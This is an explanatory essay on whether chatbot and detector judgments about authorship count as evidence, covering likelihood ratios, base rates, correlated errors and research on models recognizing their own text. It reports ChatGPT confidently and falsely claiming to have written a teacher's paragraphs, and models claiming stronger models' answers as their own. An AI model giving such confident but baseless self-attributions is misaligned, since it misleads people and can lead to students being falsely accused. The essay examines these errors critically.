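# Should a language model's judgment about who wrote a text count as evidence?

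## What a model is being asked when it is asked who wrote a text

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it. Chat products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on these models, and people use them to find out who wrote a text. They paste in a student's essay or a short story, ask whether the model or some other AI wrote it, and treat the reply as a finding. When the model reaches its answer by reading the text, that answer is a provenance judgment.

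*‘I did write that text’* reports a university teacher's test of whether an early version of ChatGPT could tell which texts it had written. The teacher ran the test after a student who suspected a classmate showed ChatGPT the classmate's work and got an unambiguous yes. In the test, ChatGPT first said, correctly, that it had written a passage on Immanuel Kant. The teacher then pasted in a deliberately flat paragraph of their own about Kant and asked, "Did you write this?" ChatGPT wrongly answered, "Yes, I did write that text as well." It also said it had written another of the teacher's passages, which was in a denser style. Yet when the teacher asked in general terms whether it could recognize its own texts, ChatGPT replied that it could not.

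### Four questions

"Who wrote this?" can mean at least four questions, and a correct answer to one can be wrong for another.

- "Did you produce this text?" is about an event. Either this system generated these words on some occasion or it didn't, whatever the words sound like.
- "Does this read like your writing?" is about resemblance. People can write like a model, on purpose or by habit, and a model can write quite unlike its usual self when a user tells it to.
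- "Did an AI write this?" sets all models against all people.
- "Which model wrote this?" takes for granted that some model did and asks for a pick among dozens.

In the Kant example, whether ChatGPT wrote a passage and whether the passage resembled AI prose had different answers. ChatGPT had generated one passage after being told to write in an unusual way, and every detector the teacher had seen had failed to flag it. The teacher had written the other, a flat paragraph, to imitate typical AI prose. ChatGPT answered "yes" for both, which was true only of the first passage as an answer about who wrote it, and fair only for the second as an answer about what it resembled.

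If a particular model wrote a text, then an AI wrote it, but an AI-written text may have come from a different model. ChatGPT's judgment that an essay looks AI-generated therefore doesn't show an accuser that ChatGPT wrote it, and a model's denial that it wrote the essay, even if true, doesn't rule out other models.

A small change in wording can change what a model is being asked. In *Tip of the day*, Horowitz reports giving ChatGPT its own answer to a law exam. When asked whether ChatGPT had written the text, it replied that it had no memory. When asked "Is this text AI-generated?", it gave a definite yes and cited the formal tone, technical language and lack of errors. Horowitz, who teaches legal English, noticed that law schools train their students to write this way. A colleague at another school tried much the same thing and was told that a human had written the text.

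Researchers now tend to ask the questions separately. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, used one prompt to ask what share of a text AI had produced ("human or AI?") and another to ask for the developer, model family and version ("which model?"). They did not ask the model whether the text was its own, so good results on these two tasks are not direct evidence about how well a model can answer "Did you write this?". The results are more relevant to the question the literary magazine Granta asked Claude in 2026, which was whether AI had written a prize-winning story.

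### Where the reply comes from

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* has the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", which could go on with "right", "around" or "back". Suppose a model gives these 70, 20 and 10 percent (the numbers are invented). If it picks in proportion, it will write "back" about one time in ten. The probability of a whole text of $n$ tokens is the product of the steps:

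$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

When a user pastes in an essay and asks "Did you write this?", the model uses the essay and the question to compute probabilities for the tokens of its reply, including "Yes" and "No", as it does for any other text. If "Yes" has a 70 percent probability of coming first, roughly three in ten users who ask will get a reply that starts differently. Many newer models write out some reasoning before they answer, but they generate that reasoning token by token too, and nothing in the procedure makes them check a fact first.

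The formula gives a probability to any text, including texts the model never generated, and plain human prose scores high (the jargon for a very predictable text is "low perplexity"). A high probability therefore doesn't show that the model wrote the essay. This is why the teacher wrote the Kant paragraph so flatly.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the model is trained to predict the next token on enormous amounts of text. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. OpenAI describes it as the step that makes the model "safer and more usable". The stock reply that the model can't tell who wrote a text most likely comes from post-training.

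After training, the weights of a model in an ordinary chat product stay fixed while people use it, so generating an essay leaves no trace in them. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models when a setting allows it. Training on those chats slightly changes a later model's weights, but it doesn't give that model a log of who asked for what.

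Apart from its weights, a model can use only what is in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this as all the text the model can refer to while it generates a response, and compares it to working memory. It includes the user's messages, any files and the model's earlier replies. Recent Claude models have room for a million tokens, but recall gets worse as the window fills, and chat applications can drop the oldest parts of a conversation. The model may therefore be unable to refer even to a text it produced earlier in the same long chat.

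A model normally starts a new conversation without the text of earlier ones. Even within a conversation, Claude may rely on the programmer's software to supply the earlier messages. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as "stateless", meaning that the software sends the entire conversation again with each new message. (A feature in beta testing lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation, for at most an hour after its last use.) The guide also says that the earlier replies "don't necessarily need to actually originate from Claude". A programmer can write a paragraph, label it as Claude's reply and then ask Claude who wrote it, in which case the only record Claude has is wrong.

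The window usually opens with a system prompt, instructions that the company running the product places before the user's first message. Much of what a model can state about its own identity comes from this prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the instructions for one version of Claude, tells the model which version it is and that the user can switch models mid-conversation. It adds that the user may have chosen a different model, Claude Fable 5, and had the query redirected to Opus 5 for safety reasons. So "you" in "Did you write this?" could mean the version now answering, the version that wrote an earlier reply, or the product called Claude, and the true answer can depend on which is meant.

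### Record, recognition or guess

An answer about who wrote a text can rest on a provenance record, which is a trace made when the text was written, such as a provider's log, a draft history or a watermark. It can also rest on recognition, where features of the text itself point to an author. When a model distinguishes its own texts from those of other models or people, this is called self-recognition, a term that implies nothing about consciousness. An answer based on neither a record nor recognition is a guess, even if it is fluent and fits the question.

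The wording of a reply doesn't show whether the model recognized the text or guessed. ChatGPT had no file to check when it said of the first Kant passage, "Yes, I can confirm that I wrote that text", although the reply sounds as if it had checked one. It may have recognized something in the prose, but it also said yes to the teacher's own paragraphs, which makes a guess more likely. By then its first yes was already in the context window and may have influenced the later replies.

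In 2026 a model can sometimes look up a record of past conversations. Citron (2025), in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*, announced that Google's Gemini could draw on a subscriber's earlier conversations, and a year later 9to5Google (2026) reported that Google was extending this to free users everywhere except Europe. For ChatGPT, Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's improved memory makes it feel way more personal* quotes a January 2026 release note saying that paying users could ask for specific details from past chats and see the chat listed as a source. Claude can search past chats for users on paid plans. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* says the search appears on screen as a tool call, with citations that link to the original conversation.

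With these features on, a model that answers "Yes, I wrote that" may have looked the text up in past chats. The user can check by looking for the search step or the link and opening the chat. Their absence is less informative, because ChatGPT doesn't search the history for every response, and OpenAI warns that the list of sources may leave out factors that shaped a reply. According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, Gemini occasionally shows its label for saved information by mistake. An outsider also can't tell from published instructions what a given session had available. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that Anthropic's published prompts omit blocks that the product adds for particular features. He got the list of blocks, which includes tools for past chats, from Claude's own account of its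 context window.

A bigger limit for accusations is that the search covers only the chats of the person asking. A lecturer who pastes a student's essay into ChatGPT can at best search the lecturer's own history, which would include the essay only if the lecturer had pasted it in before. A student who searches their own account and finds nothing hasn't shown much either, since the text could come from another account or another company's product. Claude's search also skips incognito chats, and a search from inside a project covers only that project. A match can be misleading too. Google's *Make the switch* invites users to bring their chat history from other AI apps into Gemini, so a conversation stored in Gemini may contain text that a competitor's model wrote.

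Memory features that store facts about the user are even less useful for identifying who wrote a text. Claude's memory, which is on by default for individual plans, keeps topics such as the user's work and ongoing projects. A note that someone is writing about Kant isn't enough to tell who wrote a particular paragraph.

Nobody needs a model's judgment about who wrote a text when there is a record to check. OpenAI's *How do I search my chat history in ChatGPT?* describes how users can search their chats by keyword. OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* suggests that teachers have students share the relevant conversations.

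OpenAI advises against relying on ChatGPT's answers about who wrote a text. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* states that ChatGPT "can't reliably determine" whether a text was AI-generated or whether ChatGPT wrote it. ChatGPT may make up answers to such questions, and these answers "are not reliable evidence of authorship". OpenAI's earlier wording was stronger. *Can I ask ChatGPT if it wrote something?* stated that the replies "are random and have no basis in fact", and the company's guidance for teachers still had that sentence in August 2026.

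"Random" was never quite the right word, because a reply depends on the pasted text, the wording of the question and whatever else is in the context window. It is even less accurate now that Desai and colleagues have found that the strongest models do as well as trained detectors (software trained to tell AI text from human text) on "Did an AI write this?". The newer sentence is easier to defend, but it covers both that question and "Did ChatGPT write this?", and OpenAI gives no error rate for either.

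### What counts as writing

All four questions are harder to answer when a text has more than one writer, as many do. Pangram, a company that sells a trained detector, cites an OpenAI study in which two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT asked it to modify text that the user supplied. For those texts, the correct answer to "Did you produce this?" would be "partly", even with a perfect log. In the extreme case of translation, a researcher might write a paper in Portuguese and have a model put it into English, so that the researcher's claims appear entirely in the model's words. Desai and colleagues ask models for separate verdicts on a text's ideas and its prose, partly to deal with such mixtures.

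People who build tests and detectors disagree about how much editing by a model turns a human text into an AI one. The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose. In the lightest case, the model changed a median of 2 percent of the words, or 15 words in a text of 750. Pangram applies a threshold instead, and the two rules conflict so often on edited human texts that the researchers didn't score Pangram on them. In version 3.1 of its detector, Pangram also raised the amount of AI help a text needs to be labeled "lightly AI-assisted", so an unchanged essay could lose that label. In the same version, "fully AI-generated" can include a text that a person drafted and a model then heavily rewrote.

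Publishers use the word in another sense. According to The Chicago Manual of Style's *Citation, Documentation of Sources*, many scholarly publishers want writers to identify AI-generated text, require human authors to take responsibility for it, and don't allow the AI "authorship". Under that rule, a person can be the author of a paragraph that a model produced. Conversely, a university might permit AI for correcting grammar but forbid it for drafting. Under the strictest benchmark rule, "AI wrote this" would be true of an essay whose author had used AI only to correct grammar, as the university allows.

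## When an answer counts as evidence

Suppose a university has settled what "AI wrote this" means under its own rules, and a model then answers "yes" about an essay. The answer is evidence that AI wrote the essay if the model says "yes" more often about AI-written essays than about human ones. Forensic scientists measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often an answer comes up when a hypothesis is true than when a stated alternative is true:

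$$\text{likelihood ratio}=\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{hypothesis})}{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{alternative})}$$

A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis and a ratio below 1 supports the alternative. At exactly 1, the answer is equally common either way, so it supports neither. In *Fundamentals of Probability and Statistical Evidence in Criminal Proceedings*, a guide for British judges, lawyers and expert witnesses, Aitken, Roberts and Jackson (2010) give the example of bloodstains on a jacket that are ten times more likely if the wearer hit the victim than if the wearer did not.

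This is ordinary practice in crime laboratories. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes a plan to bring the method to nearly sixty European laboratories, and the institute has used it since 2010. SWGDAM, a group of forensic scientists in the US and Canada, has published *Guidelines for Reporting Likelihood Ratios* (2025) for DNA work.

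### Sounding sure is not enough

The formula has no term for how sure the model sounds. Suppose a model replies "Yes, I can confirm that I wrote that" to 70 percent of the texts it wrote and 70 percent of the texts it didn't. The ratio is 0.7/0.7, or 1, so the reply is worthless as evidence. A user who tests the model only on its own output may still be impressed, because the model will be right 70 percent of the time. ChatGPT's "yes" to every passage in the Kant test fits this pattern, though three passages are too few to estimate a rate.

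Some detectors behave like this. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports a test on human academic texts that predate ChatGPT. A detector that used log-rank, roughly a measure of how predictable each word is to a language model, flagged 100 percent of them. Even if it also flags every AI text, its ratio is only 1. Other detectors flagged under 1 percent of the same texts, so "an AI detector flagged it" means very little unless we know which detector it was.

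A model might sound surer when it is right. If so, "certainly" and "possibly" would be different answers with different likelihood ratios. Whether this holds depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

### From a ratio to a probability

A likelihood ratio doesn't give the probability that AI wrote the essay. For that, one also needs the probability before anyone looked at the answer. Bayes' rule combines them, and it is simplest in terms of odds (a probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9):

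$$\frac{P(\text{AI}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{human}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{AI})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{human})}\times\frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{human})}$$

A hypothetical detector flags 95 percent of AI texts and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones, so its likelihood ratio is 19. A university runs it on 200 essays. The base rate, or the share that are AI-written, is 10 percent, so there are 20 AI essays and 180 human ones. The detector flags 19 of the AI essays and 9 of the human ones. Of the 28 flagged essays, 19 are AI-written, or about 68 percent, and nine students face a false accusation. The formula gives the same result, since multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 19 gives odds of 19 to 9.

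If the false positive rate drops to 0.1 percent and nothing else changes, the ratio becomes 950. The detector still flags 19 AI essays, but the expected number of false accusations falls from 9 to 0.18, or about one for every five or six batches of this size. About 99 percent of flagged essays are then AI-written.

The table gives the share of flagged essays that are AI-written at three base rates.

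| Base rate | 5% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 91% |
| 10% | 68% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |

In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) uses the 16 and 95 percent cases to show that the same detector's flags can be mostly wrong or mostly right, depending on how common AI essays are where it is used. The catch rate matters much less to someone accused of using AI. If the detector with 0.1 percent false positives caught only 80 percent of AI essays, a flag at a 10 percent base rate would still be right about 99 percent of the time.

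The low false positive rate in this example is realistic. Desai and colleagues ran several models on 9,687 English texts that they trusted to be human. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrongly flagged about 2 percent of them and caught 83 percent of AI prose, for a ratio of a little under 40. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one text, or 0.01 percent, and caught 92 percent of AI prose, for a ratio of around 9,000. The trained detector Pangram flagged none, but its true error rate on human texts could still plausibly be as high as 0.03 percent (when a test finds no errors, statisticians' usual 95 percent bound is three divided by the number of tries). At that rate, its ratio would be about 3,000, which is still very strong evidence.

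These ratios are specific to the texts in the test. Carbon flagged as AI-written 0.5 percent of 812 news articles that were published after its release and that Pangram labeled human. That is fifty times its earlier rate, though some of those articles may be AI-written.

The error rate also has to match the answer someone is relying on. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two trained detectors on application essays from before ChatGPT. Both had very low false positive rates for the plain "AI" label. For GPTZero, one of the two, the rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted lower confidence. An accuser who relies on a "mixed" label but quotes the error rate for "AI" is using the wrong rate.

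Forensic statisticians disagree about what to do when good data are missing. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* rejects ratios based on an expert's personal probabilities, in favour of ratios estimated from data on a stated population and reported with their precision. Aitken and colleagues allow experts to draw on experience where data are scarce, provided they can justify the figure. The stricter rule seems better for language models, because few lecturers have checked a chatbot's answers against a large set of texts of known origin, whereas a glass examiner has seen many samples from known sources.

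### The prosecutor's fallacy and its opposite

In the batch of 200, the probability that a student whose essay was flagged had used AI was 68 percent, and at a 1 percent base rate it is 16 percent. Concluding that it is 95 percent because the detector wrongly flags only 5 percent of human essays confuses the probability of a flag given a human author with the probability of a human author given a flag. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, although defense lawyers, judges and experts can commit it too.

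Aitken and colleagues show how large the error can be. Suppose one person in a thousand has the DNA profile found at a crime scene, and 10,001 people could have committed the crime. About ten innocent people will match, along with the culprit. If the match is the only evidence against a suspect, the probability that they are guilty is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. Someone who mistakes "one in a thousand" for the probability of innocence would put the probability of guilt at 99.9 percent.

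The flag is still evidence even though nine of the 28 flagged students are innocent, because it raised the probability of guilt from 10 percent to 68. A student's representative who argued that those nine make the flag worthless would also be making a mistake. Aitken and colleagues make the same point about a blood type shared by 1 percent of 200,000 possible suspects. It leaves 2,000 people, which is far from proof, but it cuts the pool by a factor of 100.

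The starting probability of 10 percent describes the whole batch, and information about one student can change it. Credible drafts lower it, and a fabricated reference probably raises it. If the teacher picked out the essay because the prose sounded like AI, the starting probability should be higher than 10 percent, but the flag is then worth less than 19. The human essays that sound like AI to a teacher are likely to be the ones a detector gets wrong, so counting the teacher's hunch and the flag at full value would count the same prose twice.

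### Compared with what?

A likelihood ratio depends on the alternative, so the same answer can be strong evidence against one alternative and useless against another. For example, a model might label 90 percent of its own texts, 85 percent of other models' texts and 2 percent of human texts as "mine". That answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.02, or 45, if the only alternative is a human author, but 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, if the only alternative is a different model, which is almost no evidence.

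Suppose we give this model 1,000 texts, of which it generated 100, other models generated 200 and people wrote 700. It will label 274 as its own, made up of 90 that it generated, 170 from other models and 14 by people. Of those 274, 95 percent are AI-written, but only 33 percent are the model's own. The label is therefore usually wrong, but a teacher who only wants to know whether AI was involved can still learn a lot from it. A company that wants to know whether its own model produced a scam email learns very little, except that some model probably did.

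Desai and colleagues asked models which model had written each text. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed at least 89 percent of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. Even if these three detectors had named Claude for every text Claude wrote, they would be at most 1.12 times as likely to answer "Claude" for a Claude text as for a text by Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

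Students accused of misconduct often say that they wrote the text themselves and had AI polish the language. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested something like this by having AI lightly edit research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 64 percent of the edited abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38 percent. Since a detector can flag at most 100 percent of fully AI-written texts, a Pangram flag is at most 1.6 times as likely for a fully AI-written text as for a polished one, and a GPTZero flag at most 2.6 times as likely. A flag may still be correct that AI changed the wording, but it is weak evidence that the student is lying about how AI was used. If the rules also forbid polishing, the student's explanation is no defense, and the human-or-AI ratio is closer to the one that matters.

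Even "a human wrote it" is not a single alternative. Schnell points out that a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language don't draw their sentences from one common source. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, builds an argument on this: the person marking an essay generally doesn't know how that particular student writes. The argument uses the total variation distance, a number that is 0 when two sources produce every text with equal probability and 1 when no text could come from both. For any detector that sees only the text,

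$$P(\text{flag}\mid\text{AI})-P(\text{flag}\mid\text{this student})\le \text{distance between AI and this student}$$

If a student's writing is at a distance of 0.9 from AI writing, a detector that catches 95 percent of AI texts must flag at least 5 percent of what that student writes without AI. Better software can't lower that minimum, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to do so. Garland concludes that detection scores should not be the sole evidence in misconduct proceedings.

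The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't establish how much overlap there is, and one false flag in 9,687 texts suggests that there is now very little for most writers. Garland's worry still applies in a narrower form, because an average doesn't show how the errors are spread among writers. A rate of 0.01 percent could mean that everyone runs a tiny risk with each essay, or that the detector flags everything written by one student in ten thousand, who would look guiltier with every submission.

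### Asking again, and asking another model

Suppose a user doubts an answer and asks the model again in fresh chats until there are five answers, all "yes". If the answers were independent and each had a ratio of 19, the combined ratio would be 19 to the fifth power, or about 2.5 million. That is far too high, because all five answers come from the same weights and the same essay. If a human wrote the essay, whatever led the model to say "yes" the first time is still there the fifth time.

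To see how much this matters, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model says "yes" to essay $x$ on a single run, and let $E$ stand for the average over human essays. Then

$$P(\text{five yeses}\mid\text{human})=E[p(x)^5]\ \ge\ \left(E[p(x)]\right)^5$$

The two sides are equal only if the model is equally likely to err on every human essay. If that chance is 5 percent, five false yeses for the same essay would happen about once in 3.2 million essays. Suppose instead that the model always says "yes" to 5 percent of human essays and never to the rest. Its false positive rate is the same, but five false yeses now happen for 5 percent of human essays, as often as one does. The combined ratio then can't be higher than 20, however many times the user asks.

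Strong models seem closer to the always-or-never case. Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 texts to 2026 and asked again, to check whether dates gave away a text's origin. For three frontier models, at most four of the 190 verdicts changed on either ideas or prose. Asking again is still useful because it shows whether the first answer depended on chance in picking the next token. If the answers split three to two, nobody should quote the first one as the model's verdict. If all five agree, the model is consistent but may still be wrong about the essay.

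The best-known courtroom example of this error is the trial of Sally Clark, an English mother accused of murdering her two children. The court heard that the chance of one sudden unexplained infant death in a family like hers was about 1 in 8,543, and that the chance of two was therefore 1 in 73 million. Squaring the first figure assumes that the deaths were independent. Aitken and colleagues point to evidence against this in the study that supplied the figure, where 5 of 323 families with such a death had already had one, compared with 2 of 1,288 comparison families. They recommend that experts show that events are independent before multiplying their probabilities.

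A second model is a better check than a second run of the first, but how much better depends on how many mistakes the two models share. In the batch of 200, the first detector wrongly flagged nine essays. A second detector with the same error rates and independent mistakes would probably clear all nine. If it repeats two-thirds of the first detector's mistakes, six students stay accused, and a second flag has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4 (0.95 divided by 0.67).

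There is good reason to expect models to share mistakes, because developers train them on much of the same public text. Two models can pick up the same rule of thumb, such as that formal, error-free prose comes from AI, and both will then misjudge the same careful law student. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that pairs of models had both got wrong. On a test with three wrong options per question, two models guessing at random would pick the same wrong option a third of the time. Two related models from Meta did so 97 percent of the time. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer and for more accurate models, so consulting only the best models may not fix the problem.

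*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84 percent, while the best single model scored 91 percent.

There is also some direct evidence from judgments about who wrote a text, rather than from exam questions. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The average false positive rate was 61 percent, and all seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, at most about three essays would have been flagged by all seven. The 18 essays had especially predictable wording, which several detectors of that time treated as a sign of AI. Current detectors make far fewer errors, but they can still make the same ones. For example,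 two models from Anthropic and one from Google all attributed Kimi K3's writing to Claude.

### Relevant, but enough?

People who say that a model's answer "isn't evidence" often mean that it isn't proof. In English law, as Aitken and colleagues explain, evidence is either relevant or not, and it is relevant if it has some bearing on a disputed fact. An answer with a likelihood ratio of 4 meets that test. Its weight is a matter of degree, and the ratio measures how far the answer should change someone's belief. Whether all the evidence together is sufficient for a finding also depends on the starting probability and the standard of proof.

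In their example, 900 of a town's 1,000 buses are blue and 100 are red. A witness who identifies the color correctly 80 percent of the time says that a red bus caused an accident. The testimony has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of red, yet the probability that the bus was red is only 4 in 13, or 31 percent. A tribunal would be wrong to dismiss the testimony as worthless or to decide the case on it alone.

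If a university requires only that misconduct be more likely than not, a 68 percent chance is enough for it to find against all 28 students in the batch, and it would be wrong about nine of them. Statistics can't settle whether that is acceptable. Aitken and colleagues observe that a gambler may sensibly bet on a roulette number that comes up slightly too often, but a jury shouldn't convict the casino's owner on the same figures. A 68 percent chance likewise seems enough to justify asking a student for drafts, but not expelling one.

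A court may also refuse to hear relevant evidence, for example because it is hearsay or unfairly prejudicial. The legal tests for admissibility are separate from the arithmetic.

Even a very high ratio supports only the claim that the detector was tested on. Schnell sets out the steps from a text that resembles AI writing, to a text that AI produced, to a student who used AI, to a student who broke the rules, and each step needs its own evidence. Forensic scientists similarly may testify about where a bloodstain came from and, more cautiously, about what someone did, but the court decides whether it was a crime. According to slides from NIST, the US standards agency, that summarize the European guideline, the expert assesses how strongly the findings support each side's account and doesn't say which account is true. By contrast, a chatbot that tells a lecturer "this student used AI" gives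 a conclusion about the student without the error rates the lecturer would need to weigh it.

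## Whether models recognize their own writing

Researchers have a model generate texts, mix these with texts by people or other models, and ask the model in a fresh conversation which ones it wrote. They can then measure how often it identifies its own texts as its own and how often it does the same with other texts. The best-known studies date from 2024 and 2025 and used models that have since been replaced. Two reported some self-recognition and two reported almost none, although they disagree less than it seems.

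### Paired and individual tests

In a paired test, the model is given two texts written for the same prompt and has to pick the one it generated. Random guessing is right half the time. In an individual test, the model is given a single text and answers yes or no to whether it generated it, which is much closer to what happens when someone pastes an essay into ChatGPT. The paired test is usually easier, because the model has a second text for comparison and a guarantee that one of the two is its own. A lecturer with only one essay can't provide the comparison or the guarantee.

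A model can do well or badly on these tests for reasons unrelated to recognizing its writing, such as the order in which the texts appear. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked each paired question twice, swapping the order of the texts. GPT-4 reversed its choice 25 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 58 percent, and Llama 2, a small model from Meta, 89 percent. Averaging over both orders correctly gives a model that always picks the first text a score of 50 percent, but it can't show what the model would have picked without that habit. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found that the preferred position also varies between models. Claude 3 Opus tended to pick the last answer and Llama 3 8B the first, and longer answers strengthened both tendencies.

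Differences in length can also inflate a model's score on self-recognition tests. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that in three of their four collections, their model's texts were typically 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as the human ones. A model could score well there by claiming whichever text was longer. They therefore cut all the texts to the same length, including those already short enough to compare, so that a broken-off ending wouldn't become a new clue. Whether length is a confound is debatable, since a model that has learned that it is long-winded has learned something true about its writing. But this won't help it tell its own essay from a long-winded student's.

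Davidson and colleagues removed every answer that named a model or its developer, but subtler giveaways remained. Llama 3 70B often complimented the user or expressed excitement about the question, and Claude 3 Opus often began by saying that it was an AI. When the researchers asked for at most 100 words, Opus picked its own answer 62 percent of the time if the answer had no such preamble and 82 percent of the time if it did. For Llama 3 70B, the rate rose from 67 percent to 88 percent when its answer contained a refusal. Anyone passing off a chatbot's text as their own would presumably delete these parts first, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

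The quality of the texts is harder to control. If a model labels whichever text it rates as better written as its own, it will score above chance against weaker writers without recognizing its own writing.

Individual tests avoid the problem of position but can be affected by response bias, a tendency to answer "yes" or "no" whatever the text is. When a model has this bias, its share of correct answers depends heavily on how many of the test texts it wrote.

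### Early signs of recognition

Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail. They asked for one sentence of at most 30 words for each XSUM article and three or four short highlights for each CNN/Daily Mail article. Each model then had to distinguish its own summaries from those of the other two models and human writers. In paired comparisons, GPT-4 was right 73.5 percent of the time. The two weaker models did much worse, and Llama 2 could effectively distinguish its summaries only from the human ones.

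That average combines very different results from the two datasets, though the model and the question were the same. On the CNN highlights, GPT-4 picked its own text in both orders for 59.5 percent of the pairs and the wrong text in both orders for only 2.2 percent. For the rest, its answer changed with the order. So when GPT-4 gave a consistent answer, it was right about 27 times as often as it was wrong. On the one-sentence summaries, the corresponding figures were 53.8 and 15.1 percent, a ratio of less than 4.

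In the individual test, only GPT-4 could still distinguish its own summaries from others to any useful degree. It very rarely labeled a summary as its own, even one it had generated, whereas GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to label every summary as their own.

GPT-4's rare "yes" can still be evidence, and the published scores allow a rough estimate of its likelihood ratio. Let $p_{\text{own}}$ be the probability that GPT-4 gives to "Yes" for its own summary and $p_{\text{other}}$ the probability it gives to "Yes" for someone else's summary of the same article. Panickssery and colleagues report

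$$s=\frac{p_{\text{own}}}{p_{\text{own}}+p_{\text{other}}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p_{\text{own}}}{p_{\text{other}}}=\frac{s}{1-s}$$

On the one-sentence summaries, $s$ was 0.71 when the alternative was a human writer and 0.526 when it was GPT-3.5, which gives ratios of about 2.4 and 1.1. On the CNN highlights, the ratio against human writers was only about 1.5. These ratios are approximate because the published scores are averages over many pairs. A ratio of 2.4 would raise a starting probability of 10 percent to about 21 percent. That is some evidence, but a "yes" from the best model in the study would still be wrong about four times in five.

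Ackerman and Panickssery ran both tests on one small model, the chat version of Llama 3 8B, using news summaries, answers based on Wikipedia articles, and continuations of human-written passages. When the chat model saw one text at a time, written either by itself or by a human, it scored between 52.3 and 65.8 percent on the four collections, and the lowest score was not distinguishable from guessing. The base model, which had not gone through post-training, scored between 48.5 and 50.3 percent. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat model became familiar with its own style during post-training.

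Those percentages measure how often the model gave "Yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human one, not how often it said "yes" to its own texts. Probabilities of 3 percent and 2 percent would count as a success, though a user would almost always get a "no" for both texts. A score of 65.8 percent therefore shows that the model's answers carry some information about who wrote the text, but it can't be turned into a likelihood ratio for the reply that a user sees.

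In the paired test, the chat model could tell its own texts from those of other AI models in three of the four collections when the texts kept their natural length. When all the texts had the same length, it mostly lost this ability, except against the base model, whose output was sometimes garbled. It could still tell its own texts from human ones, but usually less well than before. Much of what it had recognized may therefore have been the style that chat models share.

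### The model's own text or the best text

Davidson and colleagues adapted the security question, such as the name of someone's first teacher. They had ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, write questions whose answers would let them recognize themselves. Some questions asked for a poem or an explanation. Others asked for an arbitrary choice, such as naming any entity and giving it three powers, where a model able to recognize its own habits might do well. All ten models answered the questions without being told their purpose, and each then had to pick its own answer out of two, three or five. Each model made more than 45,000 judgments.

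Some models beat chance on average, and others fell well below it, although a model that can't recognize its own answers should be right about half the time when choosing between two. The low scores arose because models tended to claim the stronger model's answer, whether or not they had written it. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88 percent of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30 percent of the time. The order of preference looked much like a public ranking of the models' capability, with GPT-4 the main exception.

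When the researchers instead asked each model which answer it preferred, the overall pattern stayed the same. The shared ranking became much weaker when they showed the models answers to two unrelated questions, which made it harder to judge one answer as better. They concluded that the models were looking for the best answer, whoever had written it. They suggest that post-training may be responsible, since it rewards a model for producing text that people rate highly, and the model may then treat any highly rated text as something it would write.

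Telltale preambles and refusals don't fully explain the results, since Opus and Llama 3 70B still picked their own answers more than 60 percent of the time without them. On some questions, particular models were more than 90 percent accurate, and the researchers think a series of such questions could identify a model reliably. But no question brought more than five of the ten models above 70 percent, and the models did no better on questions they had written themselves.

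St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 21 models in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*. They measured a model's strength by its rating on Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Accuracy was close to 100 percent against much weaker models and below chance against stronger ones. The gap in ratings explained 23 to 34 percent of the variation in a given model's accuracy on a given kind of task. In paired tests, how often a model claimed its own text correlated closely with how often it rated that text as better.

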